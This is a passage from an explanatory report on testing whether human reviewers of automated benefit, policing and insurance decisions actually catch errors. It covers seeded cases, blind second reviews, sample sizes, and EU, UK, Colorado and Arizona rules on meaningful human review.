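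| Afterwards | "Saved" | The colleague's decision, the payment to the claimant and the developer's reply |

On the old screen, the reviewer finds the summary's 1,520 on the March payslip too, and presses Enter to approve the refusal.

On the new screen, the reviewer sees ordinary pay of 1,180 in each of the four months and an extra 340 in March, marked as back pay. They spread the back pay over the four months, enter 1,265 and provisionally grant the claim. The system's figure of 1,520 then appears with its calculation, and the reviewer can see where the two calculations differ. They choose "Change", and the form already contains both figures and the payslip. Two weeks later, they receive a message saying that the claimant has been paid and that the developer has corrected the rule.

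A reviewer who does not know the back-pay rule may still enter 1,520, the same figure as the system. The link to the rule and the low success rate for back-pay cases then give the reviewer a reason to check again before agreeing.

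## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The benefit office's new screen should help reviewers notice miscounted back pay, but the office does not yet know whether they catch more errors than before. Its software records how often reviewers agree with the system and how long they take, and neither figure shows how many errors they catch.

### What a 95% agreement rate can mean

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how closely the police protect the woman. Eticas' *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) reports that officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*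 also notes. Officials still put it at about 95% in a New York Times report published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

As with the police tool in Durham, frequent agreement could mean that the system is good or that officers are inattentive. The figure may also overstate agreement, because officers can raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thinks a "high" should be a "medium" cannot change it, and this is recorded as agreement. The current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), gives officers the final decision but still only lets them raise the result.

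The women's outcomes do not settle whether officers catch VioGén's errors either. According to the ministry, about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two ratings. But about 87% of active cases had them in 2021, so the ratings probably carried some information about danger. A woman with a high rating may also have escaped harm because the police protected her, and nobody could ethically withhold protection from a control group to find out. To judge the officers, we would need to know how often they had evidence of greater danger and left the rating unchanged.

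Suppose the benefit office's reviewers check 1,000 proposals, 40 of them wrong, and override 50:

| Reviewers | Wrong decisions caught (of 40) | Right decisions overridden (of 960) | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and attentive | 35 | 15 | 95% |
| Overriding at random | about 2 | about 48 | 95% |

An agreement rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. If the reviewers had overridden only ten proposals, they would have missed at least 30 errors. The office can work out this limit only if it knows roughly how many proposals are wrong.

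### What review time can mean

Very short reviews also limit how many errors a reviewer can catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts of company accounts for a planted wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the original statement, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. The experiment did not involve people, but a person who has time to open only one document faces the same difficulty.

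Judging reviewers by how long they spend can favor the less accurate ones, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met legal requirements. Students with an AI assistant that cited passages in the court files were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate than those without it.

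A sudden drop in review time is therefore, like a month without overrides, only a reason to find out how someone is working.

### Four better tests

These costs assume 12 minutes a file, and that 4% of proposals are wrong.

| Test | What it measures | Review time needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seeded errors among real cases | Detection of the planted kinds of error | 6 hours, plus preparing the files | Detection of errors nobody thought to plant |
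| Blind second review of 750 random files, about 30 of them wrong | Real errors that the first reviewer missed | 150 hours | Errors that both reviewers miss |
| Unaided trial on 60 files with known answers | The reviewer's own skill | 12 hours | How far the reviewer defers to the system in daily work |
| Full check of 50 overrides | The share of overrides that are right | 10 hours | Errors that reviewers let through |

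#### Seeded cases

Seeded cases can help keep reviewers attentive, but a test also needs files that the office has confirmed are right, so that it can measure false alarms. The office also has to record what reviewers do about an error, not just whether they notice it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

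The mix of planted errors affects the score. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of back-pay errors and 40% of all others. If 24 of the 30 planted errors involve back pay, reviewers will catch about 80% of the set. Only half of the real errors involve back pay, so the reviewers' real detection rate is 65%. The office can correct for this by calculating a rate for each kind of error and weighting it by how common that kind is among real errors.

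People who design tests for reviewers can easily forget to include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper rather than inserting a mistake. A benefit office testing its reviewers should therefore remove a payslip from some files as well as alter figures in others. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors may just have objected more often.

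#### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same file without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The test uses real errors, so nobody has to guess which kinds to plant.

Worledge and colleagues used this method on 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had already granted judgment because the debtor did not respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on such a case on average. Law students spent about 14 minutes, and three of them checked each case independently, following written guidelines. By majority, they found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The attorneys were checking creditors' requests, not a computer's proposals, but like people who review a computer's proposals, they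 had many routine files and little time. Because the sample was only 188 cases, the true share with defects that should have prevented judgment could be from about 2% to 8%.

High agreement between second reviewers can also be misleading. Two students agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the debt's balance. But nearly all cases met this requirement, so two people who usually said "satisfied" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement.

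The benefit office can estimate the first reviewer's detection rate from the errors the second reviewer finds. If the second finds 28 errors and the first had caught 20 of them, the estimate is 71%. This is accurate only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. In the earlier example, both reviewers had difficulty with the same errors and each caught 70%, but this method would give an estimate of 79%.

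#### Unaided trials and checked overrides

An unaided trial helps to explain why a reviewer did poorly on seeded cases. A reviewer who finds the back-pay error when working alone but then defers to the system, as the physicians did with the heart sounds, does not need more training on back pay.

Checking whether a reviewer's overrides were correct is useful only alongside a test for missed errors. A reviewer who makes one override a month, and is right each time, may still miss nearly every error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both kinds of test on an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. People checked a sample of the tool's flags to see how many were real mistakes, and the researchers inserted errors to see how many the tool caught.

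A high share of justified overrides is not always a good target. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, only about 18% of the benefit reviewers' overrides are justified at the best threshold. A manager who demanded 80% would make them miss more errors.

### When there is no true answer

Some decisions have no established answer to test reviewers against. For these, the office can use the same panel of three experienced caseworkers as in training. If the panel agrees on 70 of 100 excuses for missed appointments, the office can score reviewers on those 70, as long as it does not call the result a detection rate. If the panel splits on many cases, the office should clarify the rule before testing anyone on it.

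Risk ratings pose a different problem, because a woman may be attacked even if "low risk" was a reasonable judgment at the time. A test can still check the parts of the officer's work that have a correct answer, such as whether the form records a death threat that the woman described in her statement, but not whether the officer gave that threat the right weight.

### How many cases a test needs

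Suppose a reviewer catches 21 of 30 seeded errors, a detection rate of 70%. Another 30 errors would probably give a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares, gives a range for the long-run rate. With p for the observed share, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is:

- interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 21 out of 30, this gives 67.7% plus or minus 15.6 percentage points, or about 52% to 83%. For 70 out of 100, it gives about 60% to 78%. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the reviewer's true rate.

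Thirty seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank reviewers. If eight reviewers each had a true catch rate of 70%, chance alone would typically produce a lowest score of 17 or 18 out of 30 and a highest of 24 or 25. At one seeded error a day, testing one reviewer on 100 errors would take 20 working weeks.

The office can judge the team much sooner. In 30 working days, eight reviewers would see 240 seeded errors. If they caught 168, the interval for their catch rate would be about 64% to 75%. Reviewers should get different files where possible, because one unusually hard file given to all eight would lower every score and make the interval too narrow.

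Comparing the old and new screens takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the office would need about 350 seeded errors with each screen, or roughly nine weeks of seeding before the change and nine after.

The number of confirmed right decisions also affects how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. Gan and Gan calculate that, with 100 wrong cases, increasing the right ones from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error of sensitivity from about 0.25 to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from having seen too few of them.

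### The system alone, the person alone and the two together

Even a good detection rate does not show that review improves decisions. To find out whether it does, the office has to compare decisions made by the system alone, by caseworkers alone and by the two together on the same cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

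People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people with the AI managed 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that they found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

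*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers generative AI. It combines 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, which AI agents found and read. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second result is based on only 171 of the comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

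Results varied widely between experiments, and some combinations of people and automated systems succeeded. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. All three arrangements also used a conventional ordering algorithm. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, which is another reason for an office to run its own comparison.

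An office with a second AI tool that scores each proposal can also test how well its reviewers use those scores. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of two independent sensitivities add up to the square of the combined sensitivity. If reviewers alone have a sensitivity of 1.5 and the tool alone has 2, together they should reach √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. A result of 2.1 would mean that the two rely partly on the same evidence, or that reviewers are not fully using the scores.

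### When to change or stop the review

Suppose the benefit system alone gets 40 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and caseworkers without it get 100 wrong. Reviewers who carefully check every proposal catch 28 of the 40 errors and wrongly object to 48 right decisions. If their objections take effect immediately, 12 + 48 = 60 decisions are wrong, more than the 40 without review. If a colleague settles every objection correctly, only 12 are wrong. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so the office should have a colleague check objections before it considers retraining or replacing the reviewers. These totals treat all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be.

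Other results call for other changes:

- If caseworkers do better alone than with the system, the office should withhold the proposal until they have decided, or stop using the system for those cases.
- If reviewers improve only the back-pay decisions, they should check those and a random sample of the rest. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work between people and AI went with better results, although the studies cannot show that the division caused them.
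- If reviewers add nothing even with a second look, the office should stop approving each case where the law allows, and spend the hours on random checks, appeals and correcting the system.

If checks of only the cases that an AI flags replace ordinary review, reviewers can miss the kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this choice for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when ordinary review continued as well. Ordinary review could find the other kinds of error in unflagged cases. The rates in the simulation are assumptions, so the gap may be larger or smaller in practice.

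### Reasons beyond accuracy

An organisation may want a person involved even if the system is more accurate alone. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied VioGén and the risk tool RisCanvi, argues that public decisions in Spain need a "reserve of humanity" that restores qualitative judgment and empathy. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond, and to know who is answerable for the decision. People who still decide cases can also take over if the system fails.

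These reasons apply only if the reviewer does these things. A reviewer who approves a refusal without speaking to the claimant has not given them a hearing. If the aim is to let people be heard, the office might do more good by offering claimants a conversation before a refusal takes effect than by having someone approve every file. It should also state that aim, so that nobody mistakes the conversation for a check that catches most errors.

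### Using scores against reviewers

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of seeded errors with a false alarm rate of 5%, and the office disciplines people for missing too many. The reviewer can raise the detection rate to 90% without getting better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, by objecting to about 19% of correct decisions. In 200 randomly chosen files a day, that means about 36 false alarms instead of 10. If the office also punishes false alarms, reviewers may find it safest to look for signs that a file is seeded and check only those files carefully. They may also warn one another about test files or avoid difficult kinds of cases.

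These predictions are based on the incentives, not on a study of reviewers. The EDPS does warn that blaming the operator hinders learning, and it recommends examining the design of the tools and procedures when something goes wrong. If six of the eight reviewers miss the same merged record, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the training than carelessness by all six.

Punishing reviewers for low scores is also unfair, because scores depend partly on chance. If reviewers must catch at least 18 of 30 errors, one whose true detection rate is 70% will fail about 8% of the time. In a team of eight such reviewers, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail in any given round.

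A low score should lead first to a conversation about the missed files, then to practice and a second test on new files. If the reviewer still misses far more errors than colleagues over 100 or so cases, the office can fairly move them to other work, since the missed errors harm claimants. If a reviewer approves files without opening them, the office can see this in the software's log and doesn't need a test score to act on it.

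## Showing regulators and courts that the review was real

The benefit office's test results are mainly for its own managers, but a regulator or judge may also ask for them. Several laws treat a decision differently if a person has genuinely reviewed it, and the organisation often has to prove that someone did.

### European Union rules

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover the people who oversee high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets an amount of training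 or a time per case. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefit office's and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A decision reviewed by a person falls outside this restriction only if the review is meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) explained what meaningful review involves in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

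The AP expects reviewers to have the knowledge needed to make the decision and to understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person can master both, a team can share the work. The AP sets no minimum time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it considers a review less meaningful when the reviewer has less time. It suggests measuring how much time reviewers need before putting the system into use.

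Reviewers also need authority they can use in practice. In one of the AP's examples, a monitoring system reports an employee for poor performance. The manager sees at once that the system has picked the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the error. Training should therefore teach reviewers how to reject an output and assure them that they won't be penalised for doing so. The AP adds that trainers should not encourage reviewers to favour the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

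The benefit office carefully checks 200 of its 1,000 daily proposals. The other 800 take effect with no human involvement, so Article 22 applies to them however well the office chooses its sample. The office would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions, such as a law that permits automated benefit decisions with suitable safeguards. Going back to spending 2.4 minutes on every file might look more compliant, but in the earlier example that caught ten errors a day, while carefully checking 200 files caught about 16.

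### What the Amsterdam court wanted to know

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Ola case was mainly about what Ola had to tell drivers about its automated decisions. Some of the Uber claims came from drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team of employees then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

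The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The employees may have worked carefully, but Uber could not prove it. A job title and a description of the process were not enough. The judge in the Cigna case similarly would not accept a doctor's sign-off as a doctor's decision.

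### British rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, but people can still ask for a human to intervene.

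The Act does not specify what qualifications a reviewer needs or how long a review should take. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific in its audit guidance, *Human review*. It expects reviewers to have appropriate qualifications, adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers, and it expects a log of overrides with the reasons for them. One of its optional suggestions is "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their contribution is meaningful. This is close to a seeded case, and it is the only one of these measures that could show whether a reviewer notices an error.

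### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and public benefits. The state's Department of Law, which the Attorney General heads, adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 applies when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision. The rule then presumes that the output influenced the decision. An employer who says that the recruiter saw the score but ignored it has to prove this. Evidence that can rebut the presumption includes showing that:

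- the person deciding independently analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- they had the authority to conduct their own review
- they had expertise in the subject
- the organisation made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager just hires the highest-scoring candidate, the employer has no such evidence.

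The last item on the list is weak evidence, since reviewers who override at random would also produce it. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at an October hearing similarly asked whether to judge consumer-requested reviews by their independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Independence and quality are the better measure, because when most decisions are right, most outcomes should not change.

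A successful rebuttal only means that the tool did not materially influence the decision, so the law's duties don't apply. It is not evidence that the decision was correct or fair.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, word the test differently. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The test does not mention time, so a reviewer with two minutes per file could in principle pass it, but they will struggle to analyse "other relevant information" in a file with 40 documents.

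Colorado also lets people ask for a human review after a decision goes against them. Staney reports that the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist. The right applies only where review is commercially reasonable. An organisation that refuses on this ground must give specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Under an August draft, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins summarised, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate whenever feasible. This is sensible whatever the final wording, since a junior caseworker will hesitate to overturn a manager's decision.

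The rules become final 20 days after publication. Even then the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act immediately, because xAI, an AI company, has challenged it in federal court. If xAI files a motion, enforcement must wait until 14 days after the court rules on it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

### Arizona's rule for insurance denials

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, addresses the kind of process ProPublica described at Cigna. Before a health insurer denies a claim on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review it individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software.

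Like the AI Act, the law sets no minimum time for a review, but it does rule out checking only a sample of these denials. Suppose an insurer with the benefit office's staffing had 300 such denials a day. At 12 minutes each, they would take 60 hours, and its eight reviewers have only 40 hours a day between them. The insurer would have to hire four more doctors, deny fewer claims or shorten the reviews. If the reviews became too short, doctors would again be signing denials they had not examined, and the insurer would have to explain how they had exercised independent judgment.

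### A file that the office could show

These laws require similar evidence, so one file can cover most of them. The table shows what the benefit office might put in the file.

| Item | Example | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Role description | Reviewers may change any proposal and telephone claimants or employers | They had authority on paper |
| Training record | Course dates and topics, and a final test in which the reviewer caught 52 of 60 wrong decisions | The dates prove attendance; the test result shows that the reviewer could catch errors at that time |
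| Time per case | An average of 12 minutes, with the shortest and longest times and the documents opened | They had a chance to find errors |
| Decision recorded before seeing the system's answer | March earnings of 1,265, claim granted | They formed their own view of this case |
| Reasons for overrides and approvals | "Back pay belongs to four months; see payslips" | They used evidence; if a colleague confirms the override, they caught this error |
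| Seeded cases | The team caught 168 of 240 planted errors and objected to 24 of 480 right decisions | They catch about 70% of errors of the planted kinds |
| Blind second reviews | Errors that a second reviewer found in approved files | How many real errors get past the first reviewer, apart from those that both miss |

Only the test results, the confirmed overrides and the second reviews show that reviewers catch errors. An organisation could fill in the role description, the course dates and the times without catching any. These items still matter, because a reviewer without authority or time probably can't catch many errors, and because the Amsterdam court asked about qualifications.

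The file has to cover individual cases as well as the team's overall performance. If the hotel worker challenges the refusal, a 70% detection rate does not prove that anyone looked at her payslips. To prove that, the office needs a record of her case made at the time.

The office's notices to claimants should also match the file. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required a notice after an unfavourable decision to describe the role of any human reviewer. If the notice mentions a review but the log shows that nobody opened the documents, the claimant can use the discrepancy as evidence against the office.

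Some managers will worry that test results could do the same. A detection rate of 70% means 30% of errors got through, and a claimant's lawyer would point that out. But an office without test results can only describe its process, as Uber did, and won't know which errors to correct.

### Who takes the blame

Critics object that duties like these protect organisations at the expense of reviewers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The AP cites a similar warning from Green and the researcher Ben Wagner.

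An evidence file could make it easier to blame the reviewer. A manager can use a signed training record and a job description that mentions authority to argue that the reviewer knew what to do and was free to do it.

The legal duties fall on the organisation. Article 26 binds whoever uses the system, the company must rebut Colorado's presumption, and Uber, not its employees, lost the Amsterdam case. But this only settles who answers to the regulator, and the employer can still discipline the reviewer afterwards.

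Requirements for time and authority give reviewers some protection if regulators look at how people actually work. The Polish employment advisers had formal authority to correct the algorithm's classifications. The AP reports that their handbook said the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves". A regulator who read only the job description would have concluded that the advisers had authority, but one who also read the handbook and saw how few corrections they made would have had reason to doubt it.

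The ICO's override log could discourage corrections in the same way, unless reviewers also give a short reason for approvals and know who reads the log and why. The AP also warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm, and thinks careful communication can help prevent this.

The file should also cover managers' decisions. It can record who chose the system, who set the caseload, what reviewers warned about and what reply they got. Suppose a reviewer approves a refusal that resulted from a merged surname record. The file shows that the office had made an analyst responsible for checking for such errors across cases, and that a manager then moved the analyst to other work for six months. The reviewer could not have seen the pattern from one case, so the manager should answer for the error.

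It would be different if the reviewer had the training, the authority and 12 minutes for the case, and approved the refusal without opening the payslips. The AP says that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake when they go against the algorithm, but that incorrect decisions can still have consequences. An honest record of how much training, authority and time a reviewer had can either clear or incriminate them.
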